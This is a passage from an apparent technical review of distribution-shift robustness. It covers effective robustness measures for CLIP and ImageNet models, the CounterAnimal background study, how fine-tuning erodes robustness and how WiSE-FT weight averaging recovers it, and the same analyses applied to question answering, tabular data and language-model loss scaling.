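Multi-reference effective robustness is better suited to comparing models from the same source, such as SLIP and CLIP, since a shared source cannot explain a difference between them. Even for these models, it may disagree with the older single-reference measure. When Shi and colleagues ranked the LAION models by ρ on ImageNetV2, the ranking with LAION as the only reference and the ranking with both references had a correlation of −0.49. All these models are very close to the plane on ImageNetV2, so much of the disagreement may be noise. Shi and colleagues recommend using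 both measures for models trained on the same data.

### Artifact or benefit

Even if the plane worked perfectly, it might be a mistake to hold accuracy on LAION images fixed. That accuracy is partly a result of training on LAION, so holding it fixed can remove some of the benefit that researchers want to measure. It is like testing whether hill training makes runners faster uphill by comparing only runners with the same time on another hill.

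This problem is most serious for renditions. Researchers who removed renditions from LAION estimate that they make up roughly 8% to 14% of its images. At that rate, Shi and colleagues' LAION test set would contain about 1,600 to 2,900 of them. A model that is good at recognising drawings would score higher on this reference, so the plane would predict higher accuracy for it on ImageNet-R. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference test sets are much closer to each other than to the shifted test set, which is doubtful when one reference is LAION and the shift is to drawings. They acknowledge that ImageNet-R and similar sets may be more familiar to web-trained models, a form of domain contamination.

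The automatic labels may also favour web-trained models. If captions often use "jaguar" for a car, the LAION test set may label some cars as the animal, and a model trained on similar captions is more likely to predict the same wrong label.

The case that the gain is an artifact is stronger on ImageNetV2, which consists of photographs and had a nearly perfect fit with either one or two references. But ImageNetV2's makers copied ImageNet's collection procedure, so ImageNet models may have an advantage there too, which would help explain why they did better when YFCC was the reference.

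Shi and colleagues' results are consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding that the training images produce CLIP's gain, but the two groups disagree about whether to count this gain as robustness. Someone choosing a model to classify sketches benefits from a LAION model's training on sketches, and the single-reference ρ includes that benefit. Comparing models trained on data from the same source is the better way to test whether one training method improves accuracy on unfamiliar images more than others do with the same data.

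### Photographs chosen from CLIP's mistakes

The images in a test set can favour one group of models, just as the choice of reference test set can. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, point out that most of the usual test sets target weaknesses of ImageNet models. They built CounterAnimal to target CLIP's weaknesses instead.

For each of a range of ImageNet animals, they downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs from iNaturalist, removed poor ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a small CLIP model, trained on LAION-400M, on all the photographs. If its accuracy for an animal differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, they put the photographs with the background it did best on in an "easy" group and those with the background it did worst on in a "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with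 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. For example, the CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

Every CLIP model tested, including OpenAI's, did worse on the hard group than on the easy group. ImageNet models did too, but usually lost less accuracy than CLIP models with similar accuracy on the easy group. As a check, Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP and called the resulting dataset CounterAnimal-I.

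| Model | CounterAnimal: easy, hard | CounterAnimal-I: easy, hard |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large transformer, OpenAI's data | 86.4%, 73.1% | 84.1%, 71.6% |
| ImageNet transformer (ViT-B/16) | 85.0%, 75.0% | 85.1%, 66.6% |
| CLIP, large transformer, DataComp's data | 89.3%, 79.9% | 88.9%, 77.1% |
| ImageNet convolutional network (ConvNeXt-S) | 88.3%, 80.0% | 88.9%, 73.9% |

OpenAI's model scores about two points lower than the ImageNet transformer on the hard photographs chosen with CLIP, and five points higher on those chosen with the ResNet. As with ImageNet-A, the kind of model that looks more robust evidently depends on which model's mistakes were used to build the test set.

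But the change comes almost entirely from the ImageNet models. The ImageNet transformer loses 10.0 points between the easy and hard groups of CounterAnimal and 18.4 on CounterAnimal-I, while OpenAI's CLIP model loses 13.2 and 12.5, respectively. Most of the other CLIP models lose about the same on both sets. The small CLIP model used to select the photographs is an exception, losing 30.2 and 19.7 points. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP models depend on context, but not that they share many shortcuts that ImageNet models lack.

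Wang and colleagues found smaller losses in larger CLIP models and in those trained on carefully filtered data, but more data alone did not reliably reduce the loss. They report that these patterns also hold for effective robustness. Describing the categories with OpenAI's 80 sentence templates instead of a single sentence also reduced the selecting model's loss, from 30.2 to 23.5 points.

They also argue that CLIP's loss function doesn't protect against such shortcuts. They prove, for a simplified linear model, that contrastive training aligns captions with backgrounds when the two are strongly correlated and the background is prominent enough. In an experiment with coloured digits, contrastive training with perfect descriptions of digit and colour did about as well as ordinary training. In one two-digit version, both scored about 71.6% when the colours became random. This is compatible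 with Xue and colleagues' theory that captions help when they describe how individual objects differ, because the descriptions in this experiment gave only the digit and its colour.

### Whether the hard photographs are hard because of their backgrounds

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss on the hard group to backgrounds, but the photographs may also differ in other ways. For instance, an animal in a tree may be smaller or partly hidden.

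In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether backgrounds caused the difference between the easy and hard groups by cutting out the animals and placing them on plain grey. If backgrounds caused the whole difference, this should have removed it. For a large OpenAI CLIP model, the difference shrank only from 15.0 to 8.5 points, and for some models trained on filtered data it hardly changed. The cut-outs are imperfect, and the program used the correct label to choose among them, but the result suggests that more than half of the difference for OpenAI's model has other causes.

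In another test, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, hid parts of each photograph from CLIP to find which parts contributed most to its answer. They attributed 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% of those in the hard group to the background. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, was far more common. These percentages probably underestimate the effect of backgrounds, because a background could change which of two similar cats CLIP chose even if CLIP relied mostly on the animal.

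Agarwal and colleagues' own benchmark, in which an image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 different settings, confirms that backgrounds matter. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. It barely fell for some categories and fell by more than 50 points for others. Editing can also damage the object, but in the published version, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), people gave the edited images an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object.

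*From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers do, but does worse on ambiguous category names, such as "crane", and on text inside images. The paper's misleading images include 50 artifacts already known from particular datasets, so this comparison also depends on where the cues came from.

*SwordBench* (2026) includes CounterAnimal and interprets the drop in accuracy on its hard group as reliance on backgrounds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains on CounterAnimal images that show each animal against only one kind of background, then swaps the backgrounds in the test, so a classifier that relies on them will fail. This design depends less on CounterAnimal's original selection.

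### When the training data are secret

Multi-reference effective robustness requires a test set from every model's training source. OpenAI has not released the training data for its original CLIP, the model that started the debate, so outsiders cannot calculate the measure properly for it. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation. OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION, can serve as a substitute, but its results apply to OpenAI's model only if LAION is similar enough to OpenAI's data.

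Researchers could use several public web collections as stand-ins for the private data. If a model stayed above the trend with each collection held fixed, its gain would be less likely to come from one badly chosen reference. The formula extends to more than two references, although Shi and colleagues warn that fitting it would require training many more models. Papers still make single-reference comparisons. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* uses standard ImageNet models as its baseline. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) compares accuracy on images with a particular visual property with overall accuracy on ImageNet-X. It finds CLIP ahead on every property, but the result may depend on that reference.

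Test sets like CounterAnimal avoid part of the problem because building them requires only a model's answers, but explaining the model's mistakes still requires its training data. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger public collection, and counted backgrounds among the 100 images that best matched each animal's name. The easy background was more common for most animals. For example, they found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. Arctic foxes were an exception, with 23 on snow, their easy background, and 26 on grass. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on OpenAI's data.

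Another option is to look for signs of robustness inside the model. Crabbé and colleagues found that robust CLIP models have a few features whose activations are much stronger than average. They measured this with kurtosis, which is about 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was about 3 in the models that were not robust, including some zero-shot CLIP models, and it fell when robust models were fine-tuned on ImageNet. The method requires access to a model's activations but not to its training data. But they used ImageNet as the only reference when deciding which models were robust, so high kurtosis may reflect exposure to varied web images rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

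## How fine-tuning loses the gain and how much can be kept

CLIP can classify images zero-shot, but developers with labelled examples of a task usually fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on those examples. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on the task but tends to reduce effective robustness. Even fitting only a classifier to CLIP's features removed its effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Full fine-tuning also changes the image encoder, and it can reduce effective robustness more on larger distribution shifts.

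### The rise and fall of effective robustness

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data instead of only at the end. Most of their networks were BiT models pretrained on ImageNet, on the full ImageNet database or on JFT, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

During fine-tuning, the pretrained networks rose above the trend, but their effective robustness (ρ) peaked partway through and then fell. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, while some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights never rose clearly above the trend.

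Accuracy under shift kept rising while ρ fell, but by less than the trend predicts. Stopping fine-tuning at the peak of ρ would therefore mean lower accuracy on both test sets. The peak's position is also partly an artifact of starting with an untrained final layer, which puts the network near chance on both sets, where ρ is about zero. A pretrained network with a working classifier can have a high ρ from the start. When Andreassen and colleagues matched JFT's categories to ImageNet's so that a BiT model could classify without fine-tuning, the model had the same ρ as zero-shot CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower.

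Larger networks had higher peaks, as did networks pretrained on larger and more varied data. When networks were pretrained on random fractions of JFT, the peak rose with the amount of data and then levelled off, perhaps because the number of training steps was fixed. An extra round of training on the standard ImageNet set before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher ρ but lower accuracy than using 5,000 random ones. The learning rate, the loss and the choice between updating all layers and updating only the last made little difference.

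Networks at their peak effective robustness also make unusual predictions. Every ordinary model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of images, but the best BiT model got 10% of these right and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues saw no pattern in the 237 images that the BiT model got right. Wrong labels are common among images that every classifier misses, so some of these successes may mean little.

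Three methods for keeping ρ high all failed. The first was a replay buffer, which mixes pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. When a ResNet-18 was fine-tuned to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on ImageNet, its original task, fell from 69% to 39% without the buffer but only to 63% with it. The buffer didn't raise ρ, so preserving accuracy on the original task is evidently not enough. The second method kept the pretraining categories as the possible answers instead of adding a new final layer, and the third varied the difficulty of the images during training.

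### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the encoder and fits only a new final layer. The comparison covers ten distribution shifts, including four of the ImageNet ones.

| Method | Average in-distribution accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
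|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which closely resemble the original data, and worse on the other eight test sets. With CLIP on ImageNet, full fine-tuning scored 2 points higher than linear probing in reference accuracy (81.7% against 79.7%) but 18 points lower on ImageNet-R (52.4% against 70.6%).

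Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a linear model. The encoder is a matrix B, the final layer is a vector v, and the prediction for an input x is v · Bx. Training on a squared error changes B in proportion to

v × (error on x) × xᵀ

so B changes only along directions that occur in the training inputs. In all other directions it keeps its pretrained values. Meanwhile v, which starts at random or at zero, adjusts to the changed features and ends up wrong for the unchanged ones.

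Suppose an input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained encoder computes x₁ + x₂, so multiplying its output by a weight v = 2 gives the right answer. In all the training data, x₂ is zero. Linear probing trains only v, finds v = 2, and is right on every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes both v and the encoder's weight on x₁ until their product is 2. With very small steps, it ends at v = 1.25 and a weight of 1.60. The encoder's weight on x₂ is still 1, so the model computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is right on the training data but wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

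The remedy is to fit the final layer first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, v is already 2 and the training error is zero when full fine-tuning begins, so the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues' proof that this works covers only perfect pretrained features, where linear probing alone would be enough. They also prove that ordinary fine-tuning from perfect features keeps the error under shift above zero throughout training, so early stopping cannot remove it. In their experiments, choosing the stopping point by accuracy on the shifted data raised full fine-tuning to only 61.3% on that data, compared with 67.1% for linear probing given the same advantage.

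The evidence is less clear for the mechanism than for the remedy. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. Fitting the final layer first made both distances about twenty times smaller, so how far the features move overall may matter as much as the difference between the two groups of images.

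Linear probing also isn't always safer. On DomainNet, Kumar and colleagues found it 24 points better under shift than full fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for networks trained on each of six image styles, with 61% for linear probing and 73% for full fine-tuning. The theory allows for this if the pretrained features were poorer, but a developer may not know in advance whether the features are good enough.

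### Averaging the old and new weights

Fine-tuning can also have unpredictable effects on robustness, which a developer would miss by looking only at ImageNet accuracy. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that CLIP models fine-tuned with two different learning rates were within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under distribution shift.

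Their method, WiSE-FT, starts with ordinary fine-tuning. It then averages each weight of the fine-tuned model, θ₁, with the same weight of the zero-shot model, θ₀:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. Trying another α requires no retraining. The table shows OpenAI's most accurate CLIP model as α goes from 0 (zero-shot) to 1 (fully fine-tuned). The last column averages over the five usual shifted test sets, and ρ is based on Andreassen and colleagues' logit fit.

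| α | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ρ on ImageNetV2 | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 70.5% | +5.8 | 73.3% |
| 0.2 | 83.2% | 76.5% | +3.7 | 76.7% |
| 0.4 | 86.2% | 79.2% | +2.3 | 77.3% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | +1.8 | 76.9% |
| 0.65 | 87.1% | 79.3% | +1.2 | 75.5% |
| 0.8 | 86.9% | 78.4% | +0.6 | 73.3% |
| 1 | 86.2% | 76.8% | −0.1 | 68.6% |

As α increases, ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy under shift both rise at first. Accuracy under shift peaks at 77.4% near α = 0.35, and ImageNet accuracy peaks at 87.1% between 0.6 and 0.7. At α = 0.5, the averaged model beats the fine-tuned model by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 8.3 points under shift. It beats the zero-shot model by 10.2 points on ImageNet and 3.6 points under shift.

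Comparing the rows for 0.4 and 1 shows most directly that averaging beats the trend, because the comparison needs no fitted line. The two models have the same ImageNet accuracy, but the averaged one is 8.7 points better under shift. The guessing artifact doesn't explain this gain, since using each original model for a random half of the images would give 81.4% on ImageNet and about 71% under shift, both well below the averaged model.

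However, ρ on ImageNetV2 is highest for the zero-shot model and falls along the whole path. Averaging keeps some of the effective robustness from pretraining and adds most of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning. It creates no effective robustness itself, so the averaged model would have none if the pretrained model were on the trend.

Averaging the weights of two networks usually produces a poor model. If the networks started from different random weights, the average does no better than chance. Fine-tuning apparently leaves CLIP close enough to its starting point that any weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights stays accurate. The original model must also be able to classify the same categories before fine-tuning, though it need not have learned from captions. With a transformer pretrained on JFT's labels, averaging at α = 0.8 raised accuracy under shift by 2.2 points and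 kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model's.

Wortsman and colleagues also studied a simpler version that changes only the final layer, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. The zero-shot model was more confident than the fitted classifier on most shifted test sets, but less confident on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the averaged prediction therefore tended to match that of the model better suited to the data.

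Averaging a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version helps less when the zero-shot model is weak. Crabbé and colleagues did this with CLIP models pretrained on YFCC or CC12M, and accuracy under shift rose until α = 1, the fully fine-tuned model. Effective robustness peaked at about α = 0.4, but the fully fine-tuned model was more accurate both in distribution and under shift.

Results conflict on iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP performs poorly. Wortsman and colleagues report that WiSE-FT scored 6.2 points higher under shift than ordinary fine-tuning. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that WiSE-FT improved every method tested on DomainNet but made them worse on iWildCam. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) lists F1 scores under shift of 35.6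 for ordinary fine-tuning and 30.8 for WiSE-FT at α = 0.5, using a smaller CLIP model whose zero-shot score was 11.0. The larger model's better zero-shot performance may explain Wortsman and colleagues' gain.

They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. On ImageNet, this value came within half a point of the best average accuracy under shift. *DaWin* (2024) reports that choosing the ideal α for each image would do far better than any fixed value, but finding that α required the correct labels.

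### What changes inside the model

Crabbé and colleagues found that CoCa, an image-text model that also learns to write captions, has strongly activated features like those of robust CLIP models, again measured by kurtosis. Fine-tuning lowered the smaller version's average ρ over five shifts from 24 to 14 points and its kurtosis from 12.0 to 3.6. For the larger version, ρ fell from 34 to 21 points and kurtosis from 15.5 to 4.6.

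Kurtosis also followed effective robustness closely along the WiSE-FT path. But it fell nearly to 3, the value for models without such features, while more than half of the effective robustness remained. Low kurtosis is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model has lost its robustness.

To find out what the features represent, the researchers used 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, such as colours, textures and scenes. In two of OpenAI's zero-shot models, the direction with the most influence on the answers responded best to the textures "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". After fine-tuning, the top concepts were a martial arts gym in one model and a tennis court in the other. Fine-tuning also reduced the number of concepts that the features could distinguish, but this number does not indicate robustness, because some models trained on ImageNet-Captions distinguished just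 as many without rising above the trend.

Morelli and colleagues compared features more directly by training a sparse autoencoder on the zero-shot model. This network breaks CLIP's output into a small number of active and often interpretable features. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved 19% of the features that had been active, WiSE-FT preserved 43%, and a simple penalty on changes to the encoder's output during fine-tuning preserved 67%. Their own method, SAE-FT, preserved 78% by penalising the activation of features that the zero-shot model did not use for an image. But WiSE-FT, the simple penalty and SAE-FT had almost the same accuracy under shift, so keeping more of the original features beyond some point seems to add little robustness.

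### Whether newer methods beat weight averaging

Several later methods change the fine-tuning itself. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) keeps CLIP's contrastive loss and treats category names as captions. In *TRACER* (2026), Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues add a teacher model, whose outputs the fine-tuned model must stay close to during training. This method also uses weight averaging, since the teacher's weights are an average of the model's own weights over all of training, including the pretrained ones.

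The table compares results for the same CLIP model, a mid-sized transformer (ViT-B/16). The average covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. Model Stock is another weight-averaging method.

| Method | Figures from | ImageNet | Average under shift | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Both papers | 68.3% | 59.5% | +6.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Morelli and colleagues | 81.3% | 59.1% | +1.3 |
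| Ordinary fine-tuning | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | 82.8% | 57.1% | +0.2 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | Morelli and colleagues | 81.7% | 64.4% | +1.9 |
| Penalty on changed outputs | Morelli and colleagues | 82.8% | 64.5% | +1.6 |
| SAE-FT | Morelli and colleagues | 82.9% | 64.6% | +1.5 |
| Model Stock | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | 84.1% | 62.4% | +0.9 |
| TRACER | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | 82.8% | 65.5% | +1.9 |

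TRACER and SAE-FT beat WiSE-FT on both accuracies, TRACER by about a point on each. A different α would not close the gap, because WiSE-FT's best ImageNet accuracy for this model was about 82.6%. The newer methods therefore do better than this WiSE-FT curve at equal ImageNet accuracy. Their ρ on ImageNetV2 is no higher, though, because the trend accounts for their lead there.

The comparison is also uneven. Morelli and colleagues copied the WiSE-FT figures from the 2021 paper, and Asadollahzadeh and colleagues left WiSE-FT out of their main tables. A WiSE-FT curve depends on the fine-tuned model at one end of it, and the two papers' versions of ordinary fine-tuning differ by 1.5 points on ImageNet. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports 82.5% for WiSE-FT on ImageNet but only 61.9% on average over the same four shifts. Even within the TRACER paper, the method that fits the final layer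 first has an average of 59.4% over these shifts in one table and 61.3% in another, so a lead of one point may be due to differences in set-up.

Results with larger models don't show an advantage for TRACER over WiSE-FT either. With CLIP's large transformer, TRACER reaches 86.3% on ImageNet and averages 75.3% over five shifts. WiSE-FT reached 86.2% and 77.3% in 2021 with α = 0.4, although its version of the network took higher-resolution images.

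A fair test would give every method the same pretrained model and training budget, average the weights of each fine-tuned model with the zero-shot weights, and compare the whole curves. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) plots such curves for a penalty that favours simpler functions. Without averaging, fine-tuning with the penalty beat ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and all five shifted sets. WiSE-FT can follow any fine-tuning method, so it may be more useful for a developer to know how much a new method adds to averaging than whether it can replace it.

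## The same measure on text and tabular data

Language models that answer questions about a passage follow a trend much like the one for image classifiers. A common test for them is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, in which a model reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers a question whose answer is a few words of that paragraph. Researchers usually score the answers with F1, which gives partial credit. If the right answer is "eleven young children" and a model replies "eleven children", 100% of its words are correct but it has given only two-thirds of the right answer, and F1 combines these two fractions into a score of 80%.

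Miller, Krauth and colleagues built four new test sets for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) by repeating SQuAD's data collection process on text from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews of household products. They kept the original instructions, interface and hourly pay, so the sets differ mainly in where the text comes from. They tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on these sets.

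On average, the models lost 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, but only 1.5 on the new Wikipedia set. A linear fit to the raw scores had an R² of 0.99 for Wikipedia, 0.97 for the New York Times, 0.90 for Reddit and 0.89 for Amazon. On the probit scale, the R² for Amazon rose to 0.94. Members of the team provided a human baseline by practising on 500 questions and then answering about 1,000 from each set.

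| F1 score | SQuAD | New Wikipedia set | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

People lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia questions and 0.3 more on the Amazon ones. XLNet did as well as people on Wikipedia text but lost another 10.6 points on Amazon, so harder questions can't explain most of the drop.

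Models are more scattered around this trend than around the one for ImageNetV2. XLNet and XLNet-123, two versions of the same model, are 0.2 points apart on SQuAD and four points apart on Amazon. A ρ of two or three points on the Amazon set would therefore be weak evidence of effective robustness.

Miller and colleagues also tested models that other groups had trained on six question-answering datasets instead of SQuAD alone. The best of these, Delphi, beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon. It was also well above the trend, but many of the others fell close to the trend. Extra data had given similarly uneven results in the ImageNet testbed.

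### Zero-shot and lightly adapted language models

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models, ranging from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the reference and the average F1 over 15 other datasets, including the four new sets, as the shifted score. They fitted the trend to fully fine-tuned models.

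| How the model learned the task | Position |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, with an added layer that marks the answer in the passage | Defines the trend |
| Adapters, prefix tuning or LoRA, which train only a small number of weights | No more robust than full fine-tuning |
| RXF or FreeLB, two fine-tuning methods meant to improve robustness | On the trend |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples, with an added layer | Close to the trend |
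| Fine-tuning on a few examples, with the answer written out as text | Above the trend |
| In-context learning, with examples in the prompt and no change to the weights | Well above the trend |
| Zero-shot, with no examples | Well above the trend |

Training on few examples therefore preserved robustness if the model kept producing its answers as text, as it had in pretraining, but training only a few weights did not. Raising the number of examples from 16 to 1,024 improved the SQuAD scores of GPT models but lowered their effective robustness. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet has a similar effect.

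This robustness had little practical benefit. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over ten points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model. The two did about equally well on the other datasets, so someone who needed answers about unfamiliar text in 2022 could have used either. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites other work with a similar result, in which specialised fine-tuned models beat general language models on familiar data but lost this advantage under shift.

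The pattern also varies between datasets. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, most zero-shot and in-context models were no more robust than fine-tuned ones. The exceptions were two large models, GPT-J and OPT-175B. On DROP, scores rise quickly only once a model passes about 70 on SQuAD.

The choice of reference dataset could also explain part of the zero-shot advantage. The fine-tuned models had trained on SQuAD and the zero-shot models had not. Shi and colleagues criticise the same mismatch in comparisons between CLIP and ImageNet models. A fine-tuned model can learn habits that help only on SQuAD, such as matching its typical answer length. The 15 other datasets also differ from SQuAD in more than their text. Miller and colleagues note that human scores differ by ten points between SQuAD and NewsQA, one of the 15. Awadalla and colleagues did not repeat their comparison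 with another reference dataset.

### Robustness methods on tabular data

Tabular data, such as hospital records and survey answers, come in rows and columns. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a natural shift. In one, a model learns to predict high incomes in some parts of the United States and is tested in another. They tuned 19 methods, including tree-based models such as XGBoost, neural networks and specialised robustness methods. The best tree-based model's drop in accuracy ranged from about 1 point on income to 34 points on predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer a question correctly.

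Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between in-distribution and shifted accuracy over all tasks and methods. This is weaker evidence for a trend than the ImageNet results, which compare many models under a single shift. The correlation pools 15 tasks, so it may mostly show that tasks that are easy in-distribution are usually easy under shift too. Adding the change in the proportion of "yes" answers as a second variable accounted for 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy. But that change is the same for every model on a task, so including it partly works like giving each task its own baseline.

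Plotting each method's average accuracy on the ten tasks with several training groups comes closer to the usual comparison. Ordinary methods lie along one line, and robustness methods lie along a parallel line at lower in-distribution accuracy. Measured against the ordinary methods, the robustness methods would have a positive ρ. However, their gap between in-distribution and shifted accuracy is smaller only because they did worse on in-distribution data. They did no better on shifted data, so τ is zero or negative. Adversarially trained image models also had a positive ρ and a negative τ on video frames.

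### Causal features

A popular proposal for tabular data is to use only features that cause the outcome, because a cause should keep its effect in a new setting, while a coincidental correlation may not hold. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They sorted the columns of each table using existing research. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They counted obesity as only arguably a cause, because diabetes treatment can also affect weight.

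On all 16 tasks, models that used every column were at least as accurate, within the margin of error, as models that used only causes of the outcome, in both the familiar setting and the new one. On seven tasks, the restricted models did little more than predict the more common answer every time. Adding columns that are effects of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in the new setting on all five tasks that had them. Specialised causal methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the causes and arguable causes.

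Nastl and Hardt did not fit an accuracy trend, so these results do not give a ρ for causal models. But restricting a model to causes had no clearly positive τ on any task, which is enough to reject it as a way to improve accuracy in these new settings. More columns were generally better, but in the school task, removing the column for the skill being tested improved accuracy at new schools, even though that skill almost certainly affects whether a pupil answers correctly.

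Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that these tasks do not meet the theory's assumptions. Several columns labelled causal, such as race in the income task, were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most between settings, while many other columns were stable. That could happen if the labels were wrong or if an unrecorded factor affected both the column and the outcome.

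They also give an artificial example in which causal features do help:

outcome = a × cause + s × (contribution of the other columns) + noise

In training, s is 1. A model that uses every column is more accurate if s is still 1 in the test, but a model that uses only the cause is more accurate if s is −1. If the other columns vary independently of the cause, the full model's error is (s − 1) times their contribution, plus noise, and the causal model's error is s times their contribution, plus noise. The causal model is therefore better only when s is below one half, so a relationship has to lose more than half of its strength before ignoring it improves accuracy.

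This explains how the theory can be right and still be a poor guide for ordinary tables. Nastl and Hardt likewise questioned how realistic its assumptions were, not the theory itself. The example is also consistent with the argument in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a suitable test must reverse or greatly weaken the misleading relationships.

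Causal knowledge may be more useful to someone who has a few labelled examples from the new setting. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) prove for linear regression that such examples can identify the best of several candidate models if the candidates' errors in the new setting differ enough. Halving the difference roughly doubles the number of examples needed. Larger shifts tend to produce larger differences, so this benefit too depends on a large shift.

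### Loss-to-loss scaling

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another, a relationship known as loss-to-loss scaling. In their experiments it usually followed a shifted power law:

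L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x and L_y are the same model's losses on datasets x and y. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the same data could reach on each dataset, and K and κ (kappa) are fitted constants. Plotting L_y − E_y against L_x − E_x on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope κ, much as the accuracy trend becomes straight on logit axes.

The researchers used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. For benchmark questions, they measured only the loss on the correct answer. They then changed the training set-up and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve:

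- Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicates from one dataset moved it slightly.
- Changing the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces, made a minor difference.
- Switching between transformers (Llama and GPT) and Mamba, which processes text in a very different way, also made little difference.
- Model size, the length of text processed at once, the learning rate and its schedule, and weight decay had a negligible effect.

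The table compares models with about 420 million parameters. FineWeb-Edu and C4 are collections of web text, and The Pile combines text from many kinds of sources. The last column averages scores on the three benchmarks shown and two sets of science questions.

| Model | Trained on | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.94 | 3.88 |
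| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
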